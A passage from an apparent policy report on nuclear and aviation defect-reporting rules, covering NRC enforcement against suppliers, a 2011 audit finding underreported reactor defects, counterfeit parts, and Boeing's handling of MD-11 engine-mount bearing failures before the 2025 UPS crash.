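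Congress raised the maximum penalty from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation in a law signed on 30 June 1980, six weeks after the company paid. The law also abolished the 30-day limit, as the NRC later noted. At the new rate, 115 days would have allowed a penalty of $11.5 million.

### Rosemount's leaking transmitters

Rosemount, a Minnesota company, made transmitters that measure reactor pressure or water level for a plant's safety systems. Their sensing modules contained oil behind a glass-to-metal seal. If the seal leaked, the transmitter drifted, responded slowly, and could fail without anyone noticing. The NRC's *Bulletin 90-01* (1990) explained that this was worse than an obvious breakdown because several transmitters could deteriorate together, and a safety system that relied on them might not act when needed.

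NRC (1989) told the industry that five transmitters had malfunctioned at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in 1986 and 1987. Rosemount gave notice under the nuclear rule in May 1989, a month after that warning. By March 1990 it had confirmed about 91 failures from lost oil, and NRC staff suspected more. The only way to confirm a leak was to take the sealed module apart, so one plant with a drifting transmitter had little chance of recognizing a pattern, and the manufacturer was much better placed to do so.

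After inspecting Rosemount in early 1993, the NRC concluded that the company had known enough to act years before, but for four years from 1984 had failed to evaluate the oil loss adequately or tell its customers about it. The agency called this "careless disregard" of the nuclear rule and rated it Severity Level II, its second most serious grade. Babcock & Wilcox had been wrong about whether operating advice belonged in its reporting procedure, whereas Rosemount failed to adequately evaluate a physical fault in a delivered safety component, which is exactly what the rule's drafters had in mind.

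In 2012 the NRC cited the company, by then called Rosemount Nuclear Instruments, under the same section over its procedures for evaluating deviations. The company responded in its *Reply to NRC Notice of Violation*.

### Thermo-Lag and the false test reports

Thermal Science, a small St. Louis company, sold a fire barrier called Thermo-Lag to nuclear plants from the early 1980s. It told buyers that an independent laboratory, Industrial Testing Laboratories, had tested the product. According to *Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalties* (Travers, 1999), Thermal Science wrote the reports itself on the laboratory's stationery. The laboratory did little more than send someone to watch the data collection and check furnace temperatures.

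Plants began reporting problems with the barriers in 1989. In October 1991 the company's president, Rubin Feldman, assured NRC staff that the laboratory's work was "as independent as you can make it". Inspectors visited the company that December and found that this was untrue. In a 1996 statement responding to the proposed fine, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group critical of nuclear power, complained that 46 plants still had Thermo-Lag installed, four years after the NRC had declared it inoperable (NIRS 1996).

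A grand jury indicted the company and Feldman for conspiracy and making false statements. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 94-86, Supplement 1* (1995) reported that a federal jury found both not guilty on 1 August 1995. In October 1996, the NRC proposed $900,000 in civil penalties, or $100,000 for each of nine violations.

None of the nine was a violation of the nuclear rule. The NRC used a separate regulation against deliberate misconduct, issued in August 1991, only weeks before Feldman's assurances. The choice made sense because the nuclear rule relies on a company's own evaluations and files, so it works poorly against a company whose files are false.

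Thermal Science argued that the NRC had no authority to fine a company without a licence, and that a civil penalty after an acquittal was double jeopardy. A district court dismissed its suit in 1998 because the company had not yet completed the NRC's own process. The agency imposed the full $900,000 in May 1999. The NRC's *Thermal Science Agrees to $300,000 Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999) reports that in December the agency accepted $300,000 to avoid further litigation. The last instalment arrived in January 2002, ten years after the inspection. Because the parties settled, the courts never decided whether the NRC could fine a supplier without a licence under that regulation.

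### How often suppliers pay

The NRC's public list, *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Non-Licensees*, covers its more serious enforcement actions since 1996 against companies and people without licences. These are some of the later cases.

| Year | Supplier | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Chicago Bridge & Iron | Fired a supervisor who had told a licensee about possibly faulty reinforcing bars | Order; NRC withdrew a proposed $36,400 penalty |
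| 2014 | Chicago Bridge & Iron | A welder took a colleague's qualification tests | Order after mediation |
| 2015 | Chicago Bridge & Iron | Managers and staff tried to cover up the dropping of part of a reactor module | Proposed penalty of $11,200 |
| 2016 | C&D Technologies | Apparently inadequate evaluations of defects, and failures in follow-up reporting | Order; no penalty |
| 2020 | NAC International | Used the wrong method to analyse a design change to a spent fuel cask | Notice of violation; no penalty |

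Only the C&D case involves a charge of failing to evaluate and report under the nuclear rule. C&D, a battery manufacturer, agreed to fix its procedures, train its staff and pay for an outside review every year, and in return the NRC issued neither a violation notice nor a fine. This may well have been better for safety, since a supplier that leaves the nuclear market stops evaluating defects for it. It was still a mild response to a company that had apparently neglected the rule's central duty.

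Serious action against suppliers is also rare. An NRC index appears to show cases against non-licensees in only five of the years from 2016 to 2025, and none in 2021. The agency took 60 serious enforcement actions of all kinds in 2021, 20 of them with civil penalties, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. The low numbers could mean that suppliers mostly comply. They could equally mean that the NRC seldom finds the ones that don't, given how little time it budgeted for reading suppliers' evaluations.

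The sums are small next to what the NRC can fine a plant's owner. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #28* puts the agency's largest fine at $5.45 million, which it imposed in 2005 for running the Davis-Besse reactor with a badly degraded vessel head.

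## What the 2011 audit found about unreported nuclear defects

Reactor operators, like their suppliers, must report defects, and the NRC can watch operators more closely because its inspectors work on site. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general, whose office audits and investigates the agency from within, examined whether operators were reporting defects as section 206 requires. The resulting *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (March 2011) concluded that operators were leaving apparent defects unreported, in large part because of the NRC's own regulation and guidance.

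### The evidence

The auditors worked from July to December 2010. They interviewed NRC managers and staff, inspectors stationed at plants, and officials from selected licensees. They read the event reports and defect reports that plants had filed from June 2009 to June 2010, and the control room logs of three reactors for the last quarter of 2009. They also used doubtful cases that NRC staff had been collecting since mid-2009, when inspectors at one plant found defects that the plant might have failed to report.

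The auditors and the NRC staff used similar methods. They read event reports to find faulty components that could create a substantial safety hazard, then checked whether the licensee had also dealt with the fault under the nuclear rule. The staff covered December 2009 to September 2010 and found 24 event reports with implications under the rule that licensees had not reported under it. The auditors covered June 2009 to June 2010 and found 11 apparent cases in which the licensee gave no sign of having evaluated or reported the defect under the rule.

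When the auditors asked the staff to review those 11 cases, they agreed with the auditors about 5. On the other 6, the staff either disagreed or could not tell from the event report. Adding the 24 and the 11 together could count some event reports twice, because the two periods overlap by seven months. Neither number gives a rate of non-reporting, since the auditors did not say how many event reports anyone had read. All the cases are only apparent defects, which the staff and auditors inferred from event reports.

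The NRC already knew about each of these failures because the licensees had filed event reports. But it had no finding that the component itself was defective, which would have prompted it to ask which other plants had bought the same one. The control room logs point to a larger group of failures that the NRC had not heard about. For every reported failure of a safety-related component, the auditors found several that fell below the threshold for an event report. Three logs from one quarter are weak evidence, and some of those components may have worn out rather than been defective.

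The audit's strongest finding came from interviews. Four of the seven senior resident inspectors interviewed said that if a defective component had not caused a reportable event, the licensee neither evaluated it under the nuclear rule nor reported it. Some industry representatives described this as their standard practice. The auditors calculated that the licensees who followed it ran at least 28 percent of the operating fleet, or about 29 of the 104 reactors then in service. This figure does not depend on judgments about particular components, and it rests partly on the companies' own descriptions of their practice.

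### How "could fail" became "did fail"

The practice grew out of a clause, § 21.2(c), that the NRC added to the nuclear rule in 1991, partly so that operating plants would not have to report the same fault twice. The clause lets a company licensed to operate a nuclear power plant meet its duty to evaluate and report defects by evaluating them, and making "appropriate reporting", under the event-reporting rules. Doing so also meets the personal duty that section 206 places on the company's directors and officers.

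The clause may mean only that a plant can use one form instead of two, or it may mean that a plant has nothing to report if the event-reporting rules do not require a report. The NRC encouraged the second reading. In its official explanation of the 1991 amendments, it told licensees that evaluating an event and finding it not reportable under the event rules met their obligations under the nuclear rule. In its October 2000 guidance on event reporting, it went further and said that the only defects an operating plant might have to report under the nuclear rule alone were in parts "on the shelf", meaning bought but not yet installed.

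The difference matters when only one of a plant's duplicate components fails. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps from the same manufacturer, and one breaks because of a bad casting. The event rules do not require the licensee to report a single component's failure if redundant equipment in the same system was available, as the second pump was. The nuclear rule would require the licensee to evaluate whether the bad casting, which the second pump and pumps at other plants may share, could create a substantial safety hazard. On the reading that many licensees adopted, no one has to make that evaluation.

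The nuclear rule covers the failure of one part, while the event rules cover the failure of a whole system. The auditors instead summarized the difference as one between defects that could cause a loss of safety function and actual losses, but their own footnote shows that the event rules also cover conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working. Some licensees read the nuclear rule even more narrowly. Inspectors told the auditors that these licensees believed they didn't need to do an evaluation under the rule unless a safety function had been lost.

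NRC staff also disagreed about defect reporting. One resident inspector thought an evaluation under the event rules was enough, and another thought defect reporting was more the supplier's job than the plant's. When regional staff asked for a ruling, NRC managers replied that the question was hard to settle because people had interpreted the rule and its guidance in different ways. The NRC's explanations from its 1977 public meetings were still valid, but newer staff seldom used them because they were old and awkward to search.

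The NRC had a procedure for inspecting a plant's defect reporting, but its baseline programme, the set of inspections that every plant receives, did not require inspectors to use it. The senior resident inspectors knew about the procedure but said that there was no "hook" for it.

The NRC had taken no significant enforcement action, and levied no civil penalty, against a plant licensee for a lapse in defect reporting in at least eight years. One possible violation had been unresolved for two years. The agency had decided not to cite licensees until it clarified its own guidance. That decision is understandable, since it is hard to fine a company for doing what the regulator's official explanation appears to allow. But it left the disputed reading in place, and licensees that read the rule more strictly did extra work for no reward.

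### Fewer reports after 2001

The auditors also counted the defect reports that nuclear power plants had filed each year under the nuclear rule.

| Year | Defect reports from plants |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 22 |
| 1999 | 10 |
| 2000 | 6 |
| 2001 | 16 |
| 2002 | 1 |
| 2003 | 5 |
| 2004 | 5 |
| 2005 | 8 |
| 2006 | 4 |
| 2007 | 7 |
| 2008 | 6 |
| 2009 | 3 |

The average fell from about 13 a year in the first four years to about 5 in the next eight. Even the earlier numbers are well below the 150 first notices a year that the NRC had expected in 1992 from plants and suppliers together. The auditors separately counted defect reports that plants had made through event reports. There were 21 in one year and no more than 5 in any other, so plants had not simply switched to reporting defects that way.

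The decline in defect reports began a decade after the 1991 clause and soon after the guidance of October 2000. The timing fits the idea that the guidance changed behaviour, but the auditors did not test this, and better parts would also have led to fewer reports. The staff's search gives stronger evidence of underreporting, since it found 24 apparent defects in ten months of event reports that plants had not reported as defects, while plants filed three defect reports in all of 2009.

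It is harder to say how much danger this caused. Lochbaum (2011), in *Inspector General Faults NRC for Not Enforcing Safety Regulations*, welcomed the audit on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the NRC. But Lochbaum also pointed out that all plant owners have inspection and testing programmes to find defective or worn-out parts, so notification is not the only protection. That is a fair point about the plant that finds the fault, but it is less reassuring for other plants with the same part, which may not test for that fault until they hear about it.

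The audit covered licensees and the equipment installed in their plants, so it can't be used to judge how well suppliers were reporting defects. The inspector general had examined the NRC's inspections of suppliers in a separate audit in 2010.

### The abandoned rulemaking

The auditors recommended that the NRC revise the nuclear rule to conform fully with section 206, issue interim guidance quickly, correct the event-reporting guidance, update the 1977 explanations, and add defect reporting to its routine inspections. NRC managers said the audit would help clarify the subject and offered no formal comments.

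In 2011, soon after the audit, the NRC began adding links from its public list of defect reports to event reports that may describe defects. The agency warns on that page, *Part 21 Reports*, that it has not verified that these event reports describe defects as the rule defines them. The links help other plants find a shared fault, but only if the fault was serious enough to produce an event report.

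Revising the rule itself took longer. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022) describes the attempt. In September 2011, staff told the NRC's commissioners that they planned to lay the groundwork for clarifying the rule. A working group identified 25 possible improvements, and staff held public meetings and issued a regulatory basis, the document that justifies a new rule.

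Then the NRC began to cut costs. In 2014 it started Project Aim, an effort to make the agency more efficient and forecast its workload. In *Recommendations Resulting from the Integrated Prioritization and Re-baselining of Agency Activities* (2016), McCree, the agency's executive director, and Wylie, its chief financial officer, asked the commissioners to approve a list of work to drop, including the revision of the nuclear rule. The commissioners agreed on 13 April 2016 and told staff to monitor the effects of the cuts.

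NRC staff proposed issuing guidance instead, and the inspector general's office accepted this. The NRC planned to publish the guidance by March 2017 but published it in April 2018, as Regulatory Guide 1.234. A regulatory guide describes a way of complying that NRC staff will accept, but it cannot change the regulation. This one replaces the 1977 explanations and endorses a manual written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents reactor operators.

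Baker (2018), the assistant inspector general for audits, closed the audit the same month in *Status of Recommendations*, finding that the new guidance met the "original intent" of the recommendation to revise the rule. That finding was generous. Some of the confusion came from guidance, and better guidance could reduce it, but the auditors had also traced the problem to the wording of § 21.2(c), which did not change.

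### The counterfeit pump shaft

The 2022 inquiry began with complaints that counterfeit parts were present in most, if not all, US nuclear plants and that the NRC had lowered its standards for dealing with them. The inspector general's office used a broad definition that included copies, deliberately misrepresented parts, and parts that did not meet their specifications. Its investigators sampled one plant in each of the NRC's four regions. Three of the four licensees did not track such parts in their corrective action programmes, the systems plants use to record and fix problems. The investigators found nine reports that a licensee had coded as counterfeit or fraudulent, and confirmed that three involved parts in use.

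An unnamed NRC official told the agency's Office of the Inspector General about a plant where the shaft of an emergency service water pump, which supplies cooling water to safety equipment, snapped after a very short time in service. The licensee investigated and confirmed that the shaft was counterfeit, but did not report it to the NRC. Its compliance manager said that the nuclear rule applied only to counterfeit parts discovered before installation.

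The official took this to the NRC's specialists. They replied that, under recent interpretations by the agency's general counsel, a plant that evaluated such a failure under the event rules did not need to report it under the nuclear rule, even if the event rules required no report. Both pumps would have had to fail for the event rules to require one. The specialists shared the official's concerns but advised dropping the matter because they had already started rulemaking to restore the nuclear rule's original purpose.

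If this account is right, the narrow reading had become more than a misunderstanding among licensees, because under the nuclear rule only the general counsel's written interpretations bind the agency. But the account is one person's recollection. The conversation must also have taken place before the commissioners ended the rulemaking in April 2016, so the account is not evidence of how well the 2018 guidance works.

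In another case that the official described, about 15 instruments that monitored temperatures in safety-related areas, partly to detect a break in a main steam line, began to fail much more often. There was evidence that some had been repaired with defective parts. The NRC issued a green finding, its mildest grade, for poor maintenance. The licensee said it did not have to screen the failures under the nuclear rule because it had screened them under the event rules. It did not report them under those rules either, since the safety function had never failed completely.

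The investigators did not substantiate the charge that the NRC had lowered its standards, but they thought several facts gave that appearance. These included the end of the rulemaking and a drop of at least half in defect reports from operating plants since 2011, the year of the audit meant to improve reporting. A source at one licensee estimated that two or three parts a year met the criteria for screening under the nuclear rule, but the investigators found no defect report from that licensee in the NRC's public records. Screening does not always lead to a report, so the lack of reports does not prove a violation, but it is consistent with what one would expect if the practice described in 2011 had continued.

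Nobody knows how many counterfeit parts there are. Industry organizations had recorded fewer than 10 possible cases since 2016. The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear facilities, identified more than 100 in fiscal year 2021 alone, five of them involving safety-significant components. The department asks its facilities to look for and record such parts, which may explain much of the difference. NRC investigators had examined 12 allegations about counterfeit parts since 2010 and substantiated none.

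In April 2022, the NRC's executive director replied in *Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Special Inquiry* (Dorman, 2022) that staff had found no evidence that counterfeit parts had adversely affected reactor safety. He added that any failures the parts caused would increase overall risk only slightly, because plants have several layers of protection. He promised modest improvements, including better awareness of the defect-reporting requirements. The staff may well be right about the risk, but the absence of evidence would be more persuasive if plants had to report the counterfeit parts they found.

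Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists was harsher. He told E&E News that the NRC had recognized the problem years before and that the commissioners had stopped the attempt to fix it because they wanted to reduce the industry's costs. In its papers, the NRC describes the decision as a way to reduce its own workload, though the effect on plants was the same.

### The clause in 2026

The 1991 clause is still in force, and the NRC widened it in March 2026 to include Part 53 plants. Under the current text of § 21.2(c) in the Code of Federal Regulations, operators of those plants can also meet their duty to report defects through event reporting.

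Some operators still file defect reports. In June 2026 the company that runs the South Texas Project plant sent the NRC an initial report about a type of relay made after mid-2020.

In September 2026, the NRC proposed a package of changes that could affect such reports in two ways. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a table of its current rulemaking, lists the nuclear rule among the regulations the package would amend, so the NRC has another chance to fix the clause. The package would also change event reporting. As long as § 21.2(c) lets operating plants meet their duty to report defects by reporting events, requiring them to report fewer events could also reduce the number of defects they report, even if the NRC doesn't change the definition of a defect.

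## The aviation rule and the MD-11 engine mount

A clause that the NRC added in 1991 allowed nuclear plant operators to leave defects unreported. The aviation rule has had a comparable weakness since it took effect. An aircraft manufacturer has to report a fault only if it "determines" that the fault has caused, or could cause, one of the dangerous occurrences listed in the rule. Boeing learned of several broken bearings in the engine mounts of the MD-11, a three-engine jet now used for cargo, and decided that they did not endanger the aircraft. In November 2025 an engine tore off an MD-11 during take-off, and 15 people died.

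### Two versions in one year

The FAA issued the rule twice in 1970, so its starting date can appear as either April or November. In 1969 the agency had proposed that manufacturers report any "imminent hazard to flight". Commenters thought "imminent" would be hard to apply, and the FAA dropped it from the version it published on 19 February 1970. That version, which was due to take effect on 2 April, gave manufacturers 24 hours after discovering or being informed of a fault to notify the agency, if the fault "could result in a hazard to flight".

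No manufacturer ever had to follow the February version. In March the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade group, told the FAA that it could not finish studying the rule and planning for it in the 28 working days allowed. FAA's *Reporting Requirements for Manufacturers; Failures, Malfunctions, and Defects; Extension of Effective Date* (1970) moved the effective date to 2 July, and the agency later moved it again to 30 November. On 28 November the agency published a replacement, which revoked the February version and took effect on 30 November 1970.

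The replacement was much narrower. Critics had told the FAA that any fault, even the failure of a single rivet, could result in a hazard to flight, so manufacturers would have to report everything. The agency agreed that this would defeat the rule's purpose. It replaced the general phrase with a list of occurrences. It also changed "discovers or is informed of" to "determines", because it thought unconfirmed reports would have no value. The agency worked with industry representatives on the new text but did not invite public comment, since the old version was about to take effect.

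The list largely answered the objection about rivets, and the change of verb went further by letting the manufacturer decide whether and when its duty to report began.

### What a manufacturer must report

The reporting duty applies to companies that hold a type certificate or a licence to use one. It also applies to companies with either of two narrower approvals: a parts manufacturer approval, for making replacement parts, or a technical standard order authorization, for making certain standard articles, such as instruments. The FAA's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* currently divides the duty between two paragraphs.

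Paragraph (a) covers any failure, malfunction or defect that the manufacturer determines "has resulted in" a listed occurrence. Paragraph (b) covers a defect that the manufacturer determines "could result in" one, if the product "has left its quality system". Suppose a brake manufacturer learns that one of its discs cracked on landing and the brakes failed. It must report the failure under (a). If it finds in its test records that it has shipped a badly cast batch of discs, it must report the defect under (b) once it concludes that the discs could crack in the same way, even if every brake still works.

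The list has 13 occurrences, and the FAA has barely altered it since 1970.

| Type | Listed occurrences |
|---|---|
| Fire and fumes | Fire from a system or equipment fault; an exhaust fault that damages the engine or nearby parts; toxic gas in the cockpit or cabin; a flammable leak where an ignition source normally exists |
| Engines, propellers and rotors | Engine failure; a fault in a propeller's controls; structural failure of a propeller or rotor hub or blade |
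| Structure and control | A significant defect or failure in primary structure from fatigue, corrosion, low strength or a similar cause; abnormal vibration; a fault that interferes with normal control; brake failure from a structural or material fault |
| Loss of duplicate systems | Loss of more than one electrical or hydraulic power system; failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument |

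Under the nuclear rule, a company has to judge whether a fault could cause a "major reduction" in the protection of the public. The aviation list is easier to apply and leaves less room for argument after an incident, because a fire or an engine failure is on the list however minor the company thinks it was.

The list helps less with defects that have not yet caused anything. It does not mention an engine falling off a wing, or a cargo door opening in flight. Either would probably lead to something on the list, such as a fire or a loss of control, but the manufacturer has to work out how the faulty part could lead to that result. If it makes a mistake, it may conclude that it has nothing to report.

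The item on primary structure is different because the defect is itself the occurrence. A manufacturer that learns of a significant fatigue crack in primary structure has to report it under (a), even if it has not predicted what the crack might cause.

Paragraph (b) does not apply while a product is still inside the company. In its guidance on the rule, *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010), the FAA confirms that a manufacturer need not report a defect caught during normal production. It also advises companies to define clearly where their quality system ends, which gives each company some control over where the duty begins. An AI model that its developer is still testing would likewise be exempt. Paragraph (a) has no such limit, and read literally, it would cover an engine fire on a manufacturer's own test flight if the company already held its type certificate.

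Several exceptions apply to paragraph (a) but not to (b). A manufacturer need not report a failure if it determines that improper maintenance or use was the cause, if someone else has already reported it to the FAA, or if the accident reporting rules have already covered it. For example, under the 2010 guidance, a manufacturer need not report an engine part that wears out because of poor maintenance if the crew safely shuts the engine down. It should report a nut that cracks because of a hidden flaw while a mechanic is tightening it according to the instructions. Foreign manufacturers are also exempt, because the FAA relies on their own countries' regulators to pass on the information.

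The manufacturer must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable fault exists, or by the next working day if the deadline falls on a weekend or holiday. The aviation rule sets no limit on how long that determination can take, so a manufacturer can study a fault for years without missing a deadline. Under the nuclear rule, a company that has not finished its evaluation within 60 days must file an interim report. The aviation report identifies the product and the system and describes the fault, as far as the company knows. Unlike a nuclear supplier, the company does not have to say how many similar parts are in service or how it will correct the problem.

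Paragraph (f) lets the FAA ask for more, but only after an accident investigation or a service difficulty report (a notice of a mechanical problem from an airline or repair station) shows that a product is unsafe because of a manufacturing or design defect. On request, the manufacturer must then report the results of its own investigation and any corrective action, and supply the data the FAA needs to order a repair. According to the FAA's *Reporting of failures, malfunctions, and defects*, this power covered only articles made under a technical standard order authorization until April 2011. It now covers aircraft and engines too.

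### What Boeing knew about the MD-11 mount

An MD-11's wing engines hang from structures called pylons. At the rear of each pylon, two side-by-side metal lugs hold a steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing joins the lugs to the wing. The bearing is a ball inside a ring called the race. In the original design, the race had a grease groove around its inner surface.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes, examined the left engine mount of UPS flight 2976, which crashed at Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, the race had split in two. Fatigue cracks had started all around the edge of the groove and made up about three-quarters of the broken surface. Both lugs had also fractured. The engine and pylon came away as the aircraft was lifting off for Honolulu. The aircraft never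 rose much above 29 feet and crashed among buildings near the airport, killing its three crew members and 12 people on the ground.

Boeing had known for 23 years that these races could break. It had bought the MD-11's designer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997, and received its first report of a broken race in 2002. That failure also bent one of the lugs, leaving a 0.032-inch gap between them. Boeing advised the operator to replace the bearing immediately and the whole bulkhead, which includes the lugs, at the next major overhaul. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), an account of evidence from a May 2026 NTSB hearing, reports that investigators found no sign that Boeing put this case through its continued operational safety process. In that process, an internal board reviews problems on aircraft in service, and Boeing reports them to the FAA.

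In September 2007 mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug on another operator's MD-11, which had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing judged the crack too large to smooth out and recommended a new bulkhead. This time its safety board reviewed the case. Boeing told the FAA that this was "not a safety issue" because a broken bearing would not make the lugs fail. It reasoned that a lug crack would hardly grow, that one lug would hold if the other broke, and that mechanics inspected the mount every 30 months.

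Boeing had received three more reports by early 2009. It added one, involving a UPS aircraft, to the 2007 case instead of opening a new case. Another described a lug so deformed that it left a 0.027-inch gap. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* reports that the bearings that failed between 2002 and 2009 did so after 6,058 to 13,650 flights.

By 2011, Boeing thus had repeated evidence that a broken race could damage the lugs that held the engine on. The records of McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing had bought, also gave it reason to reconsider its view of the hazard. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had issued a service bulletin in 1980 describing failure of this kind of race as a "safety of flight condition". The bulletin followed the 1979 crash of a DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, which lost an engine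 at Chicago. Investigators blamed that crash on damage during maintenance, not a broken race, but the bulletin shows that McDonnell Douglas had once taken seriously the possibility that a broken race could bring down an aircraft.

### What the FAA and the airlines heard

Boeing told the FAA about the 2007 case, but only to say that it was not a safety issue. Aviation Week describes the notification as part of a 2005 safety agreement between Boeing and the FAA, and does not identify it as a report under the aviation rule. Paragraph (b) of the rule covers nearly the opposite situation, in which the manufacturer concludes that a defect could lead to a listed occurrence.

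The notification also left out the most important fact, that there was an actual crack in the lug. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that the agency's process never received this information and that, if it had, "the determination might very well have been different". Boeing's explanation had mentioned an analysis of lug cracks, so the FAA might have asked whether there was a real one, but a reader could easily have taken the analysis for a precaution.

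The rule probably required more of Boeing in 2007. Rohr, which supplied the MD-11's pylon, had classified the lugs as principal structural elements, meaning parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft. If fatigue caused the crack, it appears to be a "significant" defect in primary structure, which manufacturers must report without first predicting its consequences. Boeing had just advised the operator to replace the bulkhead, so it would have had a weak argument that a crack with "practically no growth" was not significant. Scott Hirsch, a Boeing executive, testified that the incidents behind the company's later letter to airlines would be reportable today, but he was speaking of Boeing's agreement with the FAA. No authority has ruled on whether Boeing broke the aviation rule.

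Boeing sent service letters to MD-11 operators in May 2008 and February 2011. Manufacturers normally use service letters for routine information and service bulletins for more serious problems. The 2008 letter discussed one incident. The 2011 letter described four race failures on three aircraft and repeated that such a failure would not be a safety-of-flight condition. Neither letter mentioned damage to the lugs.

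In the second letter, Boeing recommended that operators look for races sticking out beyond the lugs during their regular visual inspections, normally every five years. It offered a new bearing without the groove for when an old one needed replacing, but did not stop operators from fitting another of the old type.

An NTSB investigator said UPS reviewed the letters and took no further action (Claims Journal, *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect*, 2026). David Springer, a UPS engineering executive, told the hearing that Boeing had made the problem "sound almost benign", according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). Still, Funk (2026) reported from the investigators' files that UPS had Boeing's recommendation for better inspections and did not adopt it (*UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*).

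The inspections might not have caught the fault. Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* reports that UPS, in its submission to the NTSB, argued that a race can break without visibly moving and that maintenance records for the accident aircraft showed no movement. UPS has an interest in making this argument, but if the argument is right, the visual checks that Boeing had cited to the FAA as a safeguard were also weaker than Boeing believed.

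Boeing's view of the bearings may also have influenced a later decision. In 2014 it asked the FAA to raise the limit for the first advanced inspection of 104 structural elements on the MD-11, including the lugs, from 19,900 flights to 29,260, although Boeing had seen a cracked lug at 6,058 flights. The FAA relies heavily on the manufacturer's analysis, including its past safety reports, when it considers such requests, and it approved this one. The accident aircraft was still about 7,000 flights from its next detailed inspection.

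Since the crash, Boeing has said it has changed its safety process. STAT Times reports that Boeing staff admitted the bearing should have been classified as a principal structural element from the start, though its account seems to draw on the victims' lawyers. UPS found broken races on three more of its 26 MD-11s and retired the fleet. The FAA let other operators resume flying in May 2026 with new bearings, which they must replace every 4,000 flights.

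The investigation is not finished. The NTSB (2026) said at the end of the hearing that it hoped to publish its final report, including the probable cause, by May 2027. More evidence may come from the lawsuits. Focal News' *Judge Orders Boeing and Other Defendants to Release Withheld Documents* (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that a Louisville judge had ordered Boeing and other companies to give the victims' lawyers documents they had supplied to investigators.

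### The reports that never arrived

NTSB staff identified ten earlier failures of these bearings. Operators or repair companies reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA. They reported only two of the failures to both, and they did not report the last one, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, to either. Tom Chapman, an NTSB member, said that the FAA should have received reports of all ten.

Most of this gap lies outside the aviation rule, because airlines and repair stations report mechanical problems under separate regulations. But a manufacturer can evaluate only the failures it learns about. FedEx reported a broken bearing race to the FAA in August 2007, and Boeing approved the new bearing as a major repair, but investigators found no evidence that Boeing knew the old one had broken. Paragraph (a) also excuses a manufacturer from reporting a failure that an airline has already reported,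 which avoids duplicates but can leave the FAA without the manufacturer's opinion of the failure.

One report of a cracked lug on an aircraft with 6,058 flights should have been enough to make the FAA question Boeing's reasoning. FAA officials testified that four reports over so many years would not have shown a trend. That is plausible, but it is a poor defence of the system, because the FAA did not need a trend to see the danger.

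Even complete reports can be hard to use. Witnesses told the hearing that airlines' inconsistent part names and codes make it harder to search the reports for patterns, AVweb reported. The problem is not new. In 2000 the FAA amended the reporting rules for airlines and repair stations, partly in response to an internal review of how well the system was working.

Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year under its safety agreement, according to an FAA manager at the hearing, and classifies about half as potential safety issues. Between 50 and 100 lead to airworthiness directives. With so many reports to read, FAA staff have good reason to give less attention to any that the manufacturer has marked as harmless.

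The FAA would find it difficult to punish a manufacturer for a mistaken judgement of this kind. The aviation rule has no penalty clause of its own, although the FAA has general powers to fine companies that break its regulations. A neighbouring section also used to allow the FAA to suspend or revoke a certificate over a fraudulent or misleading report. But to show that a company had violated paragraph (b), the FAA would need evidence that the company had determined that the defect could cause a listed occurrence. In the MD-11 case, the surviving records of Boeing's review suggest that Boeing made no such determination.

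Unlike the nuclear rule, the aviation rule does not require a manufacturer to record why it decided against reporting. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, and Hirsch could not explain how his predecessors had chosen which incidents to report.

### A supplier's warning about the DC-10

The aviation regulations define a supplier as anyone, at any tier, who provides a product, article or service for making an aircraft. Unlike the nuclear rule, the aviation rule requires suppliers to report only if they hold one of the listed approvals themselves.

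One argument for the aviation approach is that a company that makes one section of a fuselage may not know how the rest of the aircraft would respond if that section failed, while the manufacturer that holds the type certificate should. But the regulator then depends on the supplier to warn the manufacturer and on the manufacturer to accept the warning.

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold collapsed part of the cabin floor, damaging the control cables beneath it. The crew managed to land, and everyone survived. McDonnell Douglas held the type certificate, but Convair, a division of General Dynamics, had done much of the detailed design of the fuselage and built it, including the doors.

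Fifteen days later Dan Applegate, who directed Convair's engineering work on the DC-10, wrote a memo to his superiors. He thought the changes McDonnell Douglas was making to the door were inadequate. He expected doors to come open again over the following 20 years, usually destroying the aircraft. He pointed out that a door had failed and the floor had collapsed in a 1970 ground test, and he wanted Convair to press McDonnell Douglas for a proper solution.

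Convair's managers worried mainly that raising the matter formally might leave the company liable for the cost of the changes, and they did not pass the warning on. On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened shortly after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died.

The aviation rule had been in force for more than three years. Convair was working under McDonnell Douglas's approval, so it did not have to report to the FAA, however certain Applegate was. McDonnell Douglas was covered by the rule, but the FAA already knew about the Windsor accident, and the company had decided that its changes to the door were sufficient. The rule had not required a report of the 1970 test either, because it was not yet in effect, and even if it had been, McDonnell Douglas did not receive its type certificate until 1971.

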